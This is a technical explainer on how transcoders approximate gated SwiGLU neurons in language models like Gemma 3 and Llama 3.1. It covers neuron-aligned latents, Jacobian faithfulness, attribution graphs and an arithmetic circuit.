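Some neurons depend on the leak. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set only the negative gate values to zero in a few neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which shut the gate completely wherever it would have leaked. They chose the neurons whose gate values, across many tokens, were furthest from a normal distribution. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, doubled in Llama and Mistral when they did this to 2 per cent of the neurons in each layer, and in Qwen at 5 per cent.

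At 1 per cent, all three models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. As a control, Kong and colleagues shut the gates of the neurons closest to a normal distribution until perplexity had risen by the same amount. This took about 20 to 50 per cent of the neurons, depending on the model, and left grammatical ability largely intact. In Llama, the control raised the average error on tests of other abilities by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the original intervention. Random sets of 1 per cent had much smaller effects on perplexity, so the leak seems to matter mostly in a small group of unusual neurons. A transcoder that ignored the leak could still have a low average error while losing some of the model's grammatical ability.

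*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes one such case, a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Judging by its weights, the neuron should remove the prediction "again" from the residual stream. But when "again" is a plausible next word and only weakly present, for instance after "once", the gate value is slightly negative, which reverses the activation's sign, so the neuron strengthens "again" instead.

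### Strong activations in Gemma 3 4B

How often a transcoder needs both latents depends on the values g and u take in real text. Most of a neuron's activations are close to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strong activations in Gemma 3 4B fall into two groups, which are about equally common. The gate is positive in both groups, while u is strongly positive in one and strongly negative in the other. Negative gate values are uncommon in most neurons. Of the four combinations in the table above, the pair of latents therefore copies the two that produce most of the strong activations.

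Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked the predicted encoder directions on 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22. For each neuron, they averaged the gradient direction over strong activations only. The averages lay roughly along w_up + w_gate when u was positive and along w_up − w_gate when it was negative. The derivation predicts this only if g and u are similar in size. At g = 3 and u = 1, for example, the SwiGLU gradient is 1.09 w_gate + 2.86 w_up, which is mostly in the up direction.

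Shabalin and Piotrowski report that a neuron's two effective encoders are approximately orthogonal, and so are its gate and up weights. The dot product of w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate is |w_up|² − |w_gate|², so the encoders are exactly orthogonal when the two weight vectors have equal length. If the gate and up weights are orthogonal but one is twice as long as the other, the cosine between the encoders has an absolute value of 0.6.

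Gate and up weights may not stay orthogonal in every model. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the average cosine between them rose steadily during the training of two models, and attributed the rise to prolonged training with weight decay. As the two vectors align, g and u agree in sign more often, and negative activations become rarer.

The two signs of a neuron's activation can also have different meanings. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, generated written descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B from their weights. They compared four ways of combining the evidence and chose one that describes positive and negative activations separately. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested whether the signs of SwiGLU activations, without their sizes, could identify 175 concepts from single tokens.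 The signs beat a chance baseline on at least 165 concepts and did about as well as the signs of the residual stream's entries. A transcoder that copied only positive activations would therefore lose information as well as accuracy.

### How a neuron's input and output directions align

Gerstner and Schütze classify each gated neuron by two cosines, one between its up and output vectors and one between its gate and output vectors. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. The sign of the gate-output cosine is arbitrary, because reversing both the up and output vectors flips it without changing the neuron's behaviour. This gives six classes. The last column below totals their counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B.

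| Class | Up compared with output | Gate compared with output | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Unrelated | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Same or opposite | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | 3.5% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Same or opposite | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | Same direction | Same or opposite | 0.1% |

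An enrichment neuron detects a direction and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes some of it. The conditional versions do this only when the gate detects a different direction. For example, suppose a conditional enrichment neuron's up and output vectors represent the prediction "review", and its gate detects that a verb should come next. When a verb is expected, the neuron strengthens "review" if that direction is present and suppresses it further if the opposite direction is present. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, with a sign and size that depend on the up value u. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unrelated to its gate and up directions.

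Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of neurons write along one of their input directions, and about half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 per cent of these are conditional enrichment neurons, which dominate the early-middle layers of every model. In late layers, the few neurons that write along an input direction are more often proportional change or depletion neurons.

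The proportions vary between models and layers. In the first layer of Yi-6B, 68 per cent of neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, but the next layers have almost none. Conditional depletion reaches 17 per cent in one middle layer of OLMo-1B. The classes are also not sharply separated. The cosines are rarely close to 1, and many neurons in the orthogonal output class still have outputs that point partly towards or away from their up direction.

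The number of latents a neuron needs depends on the angle between gate and up more than on the neuron's class, because a latent's decoder can point in any direction. In the standard form of enrichment and depletion, gate and up are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. If u = g, the activation is g²σ(g), which is never negative, and setting u = −g only flips its sign. In both cases the activation has only one sign and depends on a single weighted sum, which is the easiest case for a transcoder.

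Few neurons are like this. Of the 159,879 OLMo-7B neurons outside the orthogonal output class, only 1,113 have a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value between their gate and up weights. In the other 99 per cent, u can take either sign while the gate is open, so both latents may be needed. The same is probably true of most orthogonal output neurons, since Gerstner and Schütze found that these cosines are generally close to zero.

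Two latents, one for each sign of u, are enough to copy a conditional neuron whose gate acts as a switch, as in the earlier example. If the gate opens by varying amounts, the neuron amplifies its up direction by a varying factor, and the pair misses much of that variation. The pair also outputs zero when g and u are both small. With c = 2, both latents are off at g = 1.5 and u = 0.4, where the neuron's activation is 0.49. The pair has the same difficulty with proportional change and orthogonal output neurons whenever g and u both vary.

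Many neurons with orthogonal gate and up vectors are easier to copy than this suggests, because both vectors detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents the concept, its presence raises g and u together. The positive effective encoder, up plus gate, then points exactly in the concept's direction, so the first latent accounts for most of the neuron's output.

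One such neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well". Its largest positive activation in 20 million tokens, 18.6, came after "Oh", and its largest negative activation was −3.7. Another neuron promotes "when" through its negative activations, which reach −6.1, while its positive activations reach only 2.7. Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons because they strongly promote or suppress particular words, and all of them are in the last few layers. Such lopsided neurons may therefore be less common elsewhere, which would fit the even split in Gemma 3 4B.

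### Whether large gate values matter

Two latents with a fixed gate would be enough for every neuron if the exact size of a large gate value made no difference. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether language models need gate outputs that keep growing with g. They replaced SiLU with a function they call MemGLU,

c₀ tanh(g) sech(g),

where c₀ is a constant that sets the scale. This function peaks at g = 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. They trained small models of 9 million and 30 million parameters with each gate, using three random seeds and the same starting weights and data order for both.

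The two gates performed almost equally well. With MemGLU, the loss on held-out text was 0.11 per cent lower at 9 million parameters and 0.12 per cent higher at 30 million. A model can therefore learn to do without large gate outputs, at least at these sizes. But MemGLU would not make the layer easier for a transcoder to approximate, because the function is odd. A negative g gives as strong an output as a positive one, so all four sign combinations matter again.

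Models already trained with SwiGLU did depend on large gate values. In the 30-million-parameter model, only 5 per cent of gate values were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55 per cent of the total squared activation. Ge, Yang and Nie then used three methods to weaken the gate's response to large positive values in the trained models, without retraining them.

| Change to large positive gate values | Loss increase, 9 million parameters | Loss increase, 30 million parameters |
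|---|---|---|
| Capping them | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Reducing them smoothly | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Removing them | 0.40 | 0.96 |

For the larger model, removal multiplies perplexity by about 2.6, whereas capping raises it by about 13 per cent. A capped gate stays open but stops growing, so beyond the cap the neuron outputs a fixed multiple of u, which two latents copy well. The results suggest that much of a large gate value's contribution comes from the gate being open at all, and a smaller part from how far it is open. That smaller part grew about fourfold from the smaller model to the larger one, and the smallest of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that Shabalin and Piotrowski study is more than 30 times the size of that larger model.

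## What trained transcoders learn from gated neurons

If a transcoder copied each gated neuron with one tangent latent for each sign of u, its encoders would match the neurons' effective encoders. But training uses only the layer's input and total output, so a transcoder could in principle reach a low error with latents that resemble no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many latents do match single neurons. In later layers, these latents often account for around half of all activations.

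### Matching a latent to a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski match latents to neurons using only their weights. For each latent, they measure the cosine similarity between its encoder and the effective encoders of every neuron, and between its decoder and every neuron's output direction. A latent is neuron-aligned if both cosines exceed a threshold for the same neuron. Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and its transcoders predict the normalised output, so the comparison first removes the effect of the normalisation's learned weights.

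The threshold is 0.6 in some measurements and 0.7 in others. Both are far above chance, because a random direction in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.1 with even the closest effective encoder. In most of the transcoders, the neuron-aligned latents form a distinct cluster with high cosines on both sides. The cluster's boundary lies between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the transcoder.

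A local linear copy of a product predicts this kind of match. The plane that touches gu at (g₀, u₀) has the encoder direction u₀ w_gate + g₀ w_up. If the gate and up vectors are orthogonal and equally long, its cosine with up plus gate is

(g₀ + u₀) / √(2(g₀² + u₀²)).

This is 1 when g₀ and u₀ are equal, 0.89 when one is three times the other, and 0.71 when one of them is zero. A threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts the tangent plane at any point where both values are positive, as well as a latent that reads only the up direction. A match at 0.7 shows that a latent responds to one neuron's inputs and writes to that neuron's output, but not that it weights gate and up equally. At 0.9, neither weight can be more than about three times the other. The matching also ignores the latents' thresholds, so it cannot show where a latent's plane touches the product.

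### How common neuron-aligned latents are

The table shows the Gemma 3 transcoders with the lower L0 (between 41 and 47), two thirds of the way up each model, at a threshold of 0.6. The last column, calculated from the models' neuron counts, gives the share of the transcoder that exactly two latents per neuron would take up.

| Model | Neuron-aligned share of latents | Neuron-aligned share of activations | Two latents per neuron |
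|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 16.4% |

Neuron-aligned latents are a small share of the latents in most transcoders but account for a large share of the activity, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others. Their share of the latents rises with model size partly because larger models have more neurons, while all four transcoders have about 262,000 latents. The 1B and 4B transcoders have about two neuron-aligned latents per neuron. The 27B transcoder has about 97,000 for 21,504 neurons, or 4.5 per neuron, so the number of neurons does not fully explain the increase.

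At the same relative depth, neuron-aligned latents account for 47 to 58 per cent of activations in the four Qwen 3 transcoders and 59 to 65 per cent in the two for Llama 3.1 8B. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, the share ranges from 14 per cent for Qwen 3 1.7B to 59 per cent for the higher-L0 Gemma 3 4B transcoder, and exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders. In the first half, it ranges from 10 to 46 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may each respond to a larger number of unrelated things, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

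The latents that matter for a particular prediction show a similar pattern. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs, which trace how the active latents on one prompt contribute to the next token, for up to 200 short prompts per transcoder. In the last third of Gemma 3 4B's layers, neuron-aligned latents made up 56 to 61 per cent of the graph, depending on how many of the less influential latents they removed. In the last third of Gemma 3 27B's layers, they made up 70 to 77 per cent. In the first third of the layers, the share never exceeded 33 per cent in any of the nine transcoders tested this way.

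### One latent for each sign

In the lower-L0 transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons with any aligned latents have a median of two and a mean of 2.5. Usually there is one latent for each sign of the neuron's activation, forming the pair of tangent latents described earlier, and occasionally there is a second copy. Approximating a neuron more accurately would require a larger group of latents, and this transcoder has few such groups. It appears to use a single-plane approximation despite its error.

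The 27B transcoder could be different, since 4.5 latents per neuron is enough for some groups of latents to share a neuron. But extra copies do not necessarily divide up the product more finely. At layer 21 of Gemma 3 4B, two latents match the same neuron, which responds to how far along a line of text a token is. Both follow the neuron's response, but are shifted to slightly different positions in the line.

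A neuron-aligned latent is also more selective than its neuron. At layer 22, the median latent is active about a third as often as its neuron is among the 32 strongest neurons. To test whether the two agree on individual tokens, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 301 latent-neuron pairs from seven layers. The pairs had decoder cosines of at least 0.8 and encoder cosines spread between 0.3 and 1. For each pair, they used AUC to measure how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the latent is active. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

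The median AUC was 0.977, but 29 per cent of the pairs scored below 0.7. AUC depended on encoder cosine, with medians of at least 0.98 for pairs with a cosine above 0.7 and only 0.61 to 0.66 for those between 0.3 and 0.7. A latent can therefore write in a neuron's output direction but be active on largely different tokens.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how many neurons a transcoder covers, using TopK transcoders with K = 64 trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with widths from about 32,000 latents to a million. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, the share of neurons with at least one matching latent rose from 78 per cent at the smallest width to 93 per cent at 256,000 latents, and stayed there at larger widths. With a threshold of 0.9, the share rose from 56 to 86 per cent, then fell to 85.

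These figures compare only decoders and count a match with either sign of a neuron. Fewer neurons have latents that match on both sides. At a width of 256,000, the transcoder had about 14,200 neuron-aligned latents. A full set of pairs for the layer's 10,240 neurons would need 20,480, so at least 30 per cent of the sign-specific copies are missing. Widening the transcoder to a million latents lowered the count to 11,500. Beyond a certain width, extra latents do not supply the missing copies, possibly because latents that compete for the same K places become more specialised.

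### Agreement between training runs

If latents reflect something real in the MLP, retraining the transcoder with a different random seed should produce them again. Sparse autoencoders often fail this test. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30 per cent of the latents in a 131,000-latent autoencoder for Llama 3 8B reappeared in a run with a different seed.

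Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the test to pairs of their TopK transcoders. A latent recurs if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other run. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Width | Latents that recur | Neuron-aligned latents | Both | Neuron-aligned share of recurring latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
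| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

About nine in ten neuron-aligned latents recur at every width, compared with about 3 per cent of the other latents at a width of 256,000. A transcoder with a million latents contains 22,000 that recur, slightly more than the 20,480 needed for a complete set of neuron pairs.

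The result depends on the activation rule. Of the about 262,000 latents in a JumpReLU transcoder, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron-aligned, so at least four fifths of the reproducible latents match no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these latents. Paulo and Belrose had also found that the activation rule matters in autoencoders, with TopK ones more sensitive to the seed than ReLU ones at the same sparsity. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders use JumpReLU, so most of their reproducible latents may not be copies of neurons.

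Latents that don't recur across training runs may still reflect something reproducible. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied autoencoders across many seeds and found that unstable latents have little individual effect but together span low-dimensional subspaces that reappear in every run. Each run divides such a subspace into different directions, so a test that compares latents one at a time would count all of them as failing to recur.

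Part of the instability comes from training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoders of latents that match no neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions after training. For neuron-aligned latents, the median was close to zero, as expected for unrelated directions. Many encoders therefore still point partly in an arbitrary direction, which lowers their cosine with any neuron and with their counterparts in another run. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they ended near a neuron. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share with an encoder cosine above 0.5 from 11 to 92 per cent, so the number of neuron-aligned latents partly depends on the training recipe. All these comparisons use one layer of one model.

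### How the derivatives compare

Matching weights show which neuron a latent resembles. A stricter test is whether the transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the MLP does. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs form the Jacobian. For a gated MLP it is

J(x) = W_down [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(σ(g)) W_up],

where g and u now stand for the lists of all neurons' gate and up values, and diag places a list on the diagonal of a matrix. Each neuron contributes its output direction multiplied by its gradient, which is about u w_gate + g w_up when the gate is well open and so changes whenever g or u does.

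A transcoder's Jacobian is simpler:

J_TC(x) = Σ d_k e_kᵀ, summed over the active latents k.

The input determines which latents are active, but each active latent always contributes the same matrix to the sum, its decoder times its encoder. The table compares a SwiGLU neuron with the tangent latent ReLU(2(g + u) − 4), which is active in all three rows. The middle columns show how fast the neuron's activation rises with g and with u.

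| g | u | Neuron's slope in g | Neuron's slope in u | Latent's slope in g and in u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.18 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.05 | 3.93 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.71 | 0.73 | 2 |

The latent's slopes are nearly right at (2, 2), where its plane touches the pure product. In the other rows, one slope is about half the correct value and the other is two to three times the correct value.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the full Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP by flattening each into a vector and taking the cosine between them. This measure comes from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the average cosine was about 0.3 over 64 passages of web text. The neuron-aligned latents alone also scored about 0.3, and all the other latents together scored about 0.05. The exact value for the whole transcoder is uncertain,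 because a separate evaluation of the same layer gives 0.20 for the lower-L0 transcoder and 0.30 for the higher-L0 one.

These cosines are low. When the transcoder's Jacobian is rescaled to fit the MLP's as closely as possible, it accounts for a share of the MLP Jacobian's squared norm equal to the square of the cosine. That share is 9 per cent for a cosine of 0.3 and 0.25 per cent for a cosine of 0.05.

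No transcoder this sparse could score close to 1. Each active latent adds a matrix of rank one, so with 47 active latents the Jacobian has a rank of at most 47, whereas thousands of neurons contribute to the MLP's. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate the best possible score from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into rank-one parts ordered by size. If the parts have sizes s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the best cosine with L parts is

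√(sum of the L largest s² / sum of all s²).

They then kept only the MLP's own most active neurons on each token, as many as there were active latents. These pruned neurons have the same rank limit but keep their true gradients. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, the pruned neurons matched the MLP's derivatives better than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2, and came most of the way to the SVD ceiling. A much better match is therefore possible with the same number of active units. But pruned neurons do worse on FVU, so a better match to the derivatives does not guarantee a better copy of the output.

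A neuron-aligned latent has, by definition, an encoder and decoder similar to a neuron's. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of such encoder-decoder products, so the latent should score well on this test whenever its neuron is strongly active. The low score of the other latents is more informative, because accurate combinations of several neurons should also match part of the Jacobian.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can give correct outputs with the wrong derivatives. The original layer takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one input, with its first three entries equal to 1 and the rest 0, made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a single latent that activated on this whole pattern and reproduced it. Using one latent instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty. For instance, a latent with activation ReLU(x₁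 + x₂ + x₃ − 2) would reproduce the repeated input exactly by adding its activation to each of the first three outputs. But raising x₁ by 0.1 would raise all three outputs by 0.1, while in the original layer only the first would change. Adding a training penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's removed the memorised pattern.

Olah still doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, the Jacobian should have one large part for the concept and nine small ones that are side effects of sharing. A good explanation could leave those nine out. Some of the gap between 0.3 and 1 might therefore be acceptable, but this doesn't explain why the latents that match no neuron contribute so little.

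### What this means for attribution graphs

An edge in an attribution graph is the direct contribution of one latent to another. A path that enters a latent through its encoder and leaves through its decoder corresponds to one term of the transcoder's Jacobian. If that term doesn't match anything in the MLP's Jacobian, the path describes the transcoder's computation but may not describe the model's.

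Even when a path runs through a neuron-aligned latent, and the graph therefore shows the right neuron, the graph can misstate the relative influence of that neuron's causes. Suppose g = 4 and u = 1, and one earlier latent adds 0.5 to g and another adds 0.5 to u. The tangent latent from the table gives both an edge of 1. In the SwiGLU neuron, however, a small change in u has nearly four times the effect of the same change in g, so the second latent has much more influence than the first.

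Such errors can go unnoticed because the graph reproduces the model's output exactly on the chosen prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get this exact match by adding each layer's reconstruction error as a fixed quantity. They warn that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they test the graphs by changing latents and measuring the effect on the original model. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several later layers, on an 18-layer model. The influence that a graph assigned to one latent over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. One layer after a change, the replacement model's response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original model's, but the error was substantial and grew over further layers.

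Those results are better than a Jacobian alignment of 0.3 might suggest, although they come from a different model and type of transcoder. The tests also differ, because Jacobian alignment compares responses to tiny changes in every input direction, including many that no latent writes to, while Ameisen and colleagues made larger changes along directions that latents use. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured faithfulness only with the Jacobian, so their results are a reason to check individual edges by experiment, but they don't show that most edges are wrong.

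Another option is to trace circuits through the neurons themselves, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They calculate new edge weights for every input. For a product gu, multiplying each slope by its input and adding the results gives 2gu, so their "half rule" halves the slopes to make the contributions add up to gu. For a bilinear neuron with g = 4 and u = 1, each unit of g gets a weight of 0.5 and each unit of u a weight of 2, which keeps the ratio between the true slopes.

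With this method, about 200 neurons were enough to explain almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb form on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. The drawback is that the edges apply to one input at a time, unlike the fixed weights between transcoder latents.

### What latents that match no neuron can detect

Some latents that match no neuron have clear success at detecting word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a single transcoder latent or neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B could detect each of 1,500 common pairs, such as "public health". The test texts included some with the full pair and some with only one of its words. For each pair, they chose the best latent and the best neuron, then found the passage that activated each most in a large sample of web text. That passage contained the word pair in 75.6 per cent of cases for latents and 0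 per cent for neurons.

A ReLU latent suits this task because it can compute the AND of two on/off values exactly. A classifier that uses several neurons from the gated layer can detect the pairs with an AUC of about 0.99, so the layer does contain information about them. But no individual neuron responds most strongly to a given pair. A latent can combine this scattered information into a single readable unit.

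How often this happens depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder passed the test on only 2.6 per cent of pairs, while a version also trained to reconstruct well from smaller subsets of its latents passed on 21.7 per cent. Neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B reached 20.1 per cent without any transcoder, perhaps because that model has many more neurons in each layer. The advantage of latents also seems specific to rare, precise patterns. On 113 broader classification tasks, such as sentiment and code, the best single neuron matched or beat the best latent in every model.

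The word-pair tests cover layers 0 to 5, while the Jacobian results above come from later layers. An example from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B suggests what other latents might do there. The prompt asks for a translation of "красное", the Russian word for "red". Three relevant neurons are active, but none has "red" as its only meaning:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responds to many colours and to the word "color".
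- Neuron 10102 responds to similar-looking pieces of text, including "red", "ted" and "teddy".

Two latents in a TopK transcoder are only weakly aligned with neuron 5039, and all their strongest examples contain the token "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated each latent's decoder with a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions. For the first latent, the largest weights were 0.68 on neuron 5039 and 0.38 on neuron 7405. The sum had a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For the second, the cosine rose from 0.58 to 0.78. Evidence for "red or transparent" and evidence for "a colour" together point to "red", and a threshold on their sum can exclude cases where only one is present.

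The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer had no such latents in this circuit. It had copies of the three neurons instead, and the copy of neuron 5039 still responded to both "red" and "transparent". The example shows that a transcoder can separate a neuron's meanings, but not that transcoders usually do.

Broader evidence suggests that many latents are related to small groups of neurons. In the lower-L0 Gemma 3 4B transcoder at layer 22, the neuron whose weights were most similar to a latent's was among the 128 most active neurons 63 per cent of the time when that latent was active, compared with about 1 per cent expected for a random neuron. At least one of the next three most similar neurons was in that group 75 per cent of the time. Such latents could usefully summarise what the neurons jointly represent, even if they reproduce the layer's derivatives badly.

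### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Researchers already know which neurons perform the computation in some arithmetic tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts the result to February in later layers. It uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours.

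The addition takes place largely in 28 neurons of the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group represents the sum as an angle on a circle. Adding angles involves products, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

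Some of these neurons clearly use their gate for this purpose. In questions about time, one neuron's gate value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up value is high when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Their product is large only when both conditions hold. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, the gate responds to one number and the up value to the other on questions about months, weekdays and hours. For ordinary sums, both gate and up respond to both numbers.

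Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that write to the same part of the residual stream and found between 48 and 87 in each of three transcoders. Most were close copies of the addition neurons. In the transcoder with 87, they divided the latents into 63 whose decoders closely matched a neuron and 24 that matched less well. They then plotted each latent's activation for every pair of numbers from 1 to 99. The patterns of the 63 had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their matching neurons, while only ten of the 24 were active on sums.

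They then subtracted the latents' contributions from the MLP's output in the original model, where accuracy on sums was 94.3 per cent.

| Contributions removed | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched latents | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | No noticeable change |

Removing all 87 latents does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder has captured most of this mechanism. Removing the latents goes beyond the Jacobian test because it eliminates whole contributions instead of measuring tiny changes.

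Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 less closely matched latents are artefacts of incomplete training. The accuracies do not fully support this. Removing only the 24 has no noticeable effect, and removing only the 63 close copies lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, but removing both groups lowers it by a further 45. The two groups may partly duplicate each other, so that the model can lose either one if it keeps the other. Alternatively, the model may tolerate a moderate loss at this layer and fail only after a larger one. In either case, the less closely matched latents carry part of the output that the model uses for addition, and a circuit that left them out would be incomplete.

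## Reconstruction error and model behaviour on Gemma and Llama

Many transcoder latents are close copies of gated neurons, but this doesn't show how well a whole transcoder can replace the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish tests of reconstruction, which usually measure FVU, from tests of replacement, which usually measure KL divergence. On Gemma and Llama, different methods often do best on the two kinds of test.

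### Reading the behavioural measures

KL divergence compares the probabilities that the original and modified models give to a next token drawn at random from the original model's predictions. If the KL is 0.77 in natural-log units, the modified model gives the token about 0.46 times its original probability, on a geometric average. If the KL is 4.59, the factor is about 0.01.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) mainly reports the increase in loss instead, which measures how much worse the modified model predicts the actual next token. The loss can fall even when the KL is large. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 0.2 while the modified model gives it 0.8. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22, but the KL is 0.83 because the predictions have changed a great deal. Lieberum and colleagues saw the loss fall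 in some cases when they inserted sparse autoencoders trained on the base Gemma 2 9B into the instruction-tuned version and tested it on user prompts.

Both measures also depend on how researchers insert the transcoders. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three procedures:

- Single-layer replacement changes one MLP and leaves the others alone.
- Clean-input replacement changes every MLP, but each transcoder receives the residual stream from the unmodified model.
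- Error-propagating replacement also changes every MLP, and each transcoder receives a residual stream that contains the errors of earlier ones.

The three procedures would give the same result for a perfect copy but usually don't for an imperfect one, so their KL values are not comparable. Single-layer results tend to look good because, as Lieberum and colleagues point out, one MLP typically contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Even a large error in its output may have a limited effect on the loss.

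### From Gemma Scope to Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope is an open collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 that includes one set of transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B. Each transcoder has 16,384 latents for a layer of 9,216 neurons, too few to give every neuron two latents, one for each sign. At the same L0, the transcoders increased the loss more than sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 small.

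The sparse autoencoder's task is easier in one respect, because its input is the MLP's output, and the multiplications have already taken place. Lieberum and colleagues suggest gated MLPs as one possible cause of the reversal, but also list differences in training and possible implementation errors.

Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents for every layer, aiming for an L0 of 10 or 100. For four layers of each model, they added an intermediate width and used L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. Their training penalises the squared difference between the number of active latents and the target L0, rather than penalising every active latent equally.

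The labels on these transcoders don't reliably indicate their sparsity. According to McDougall and colleagues, the release page for the instruction-tuned 4B model describes a "small" L0 as 10 to 20 and a "large" one as 60 to 150. For the base 4B model, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an L0 of 47 for the transcoder they call "small" and 154 for the one they call "big".

Width also matters, and Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against transcoders with fewer than four latents per neuron. The 16,000-latent transcoders are below this limit for every Gemma 3 model from 1B upwards, and the one for Gemma 3 27B has fewer latents than the MLP has neurons. The narrower Llama 3.1 8B transcoder is also below the limit, with about 2.3 latents per neuron.

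### What a skip connection can absorb

As explained earlier, a skip connection can absorb the linear part of each neuron's product but not the interaction. For a whole bilinear layer, adding up the linear parts gives the matrix

W_skip = W_down [diag(ū) W_gate + diag(ḡ) W_up],

where ḡ and ū are the lists of the neurons' mean gate and up values. This matrix is also the layer's Jacobian at the average input, and it is the best linear fit if the inputs follow a normal distribution.

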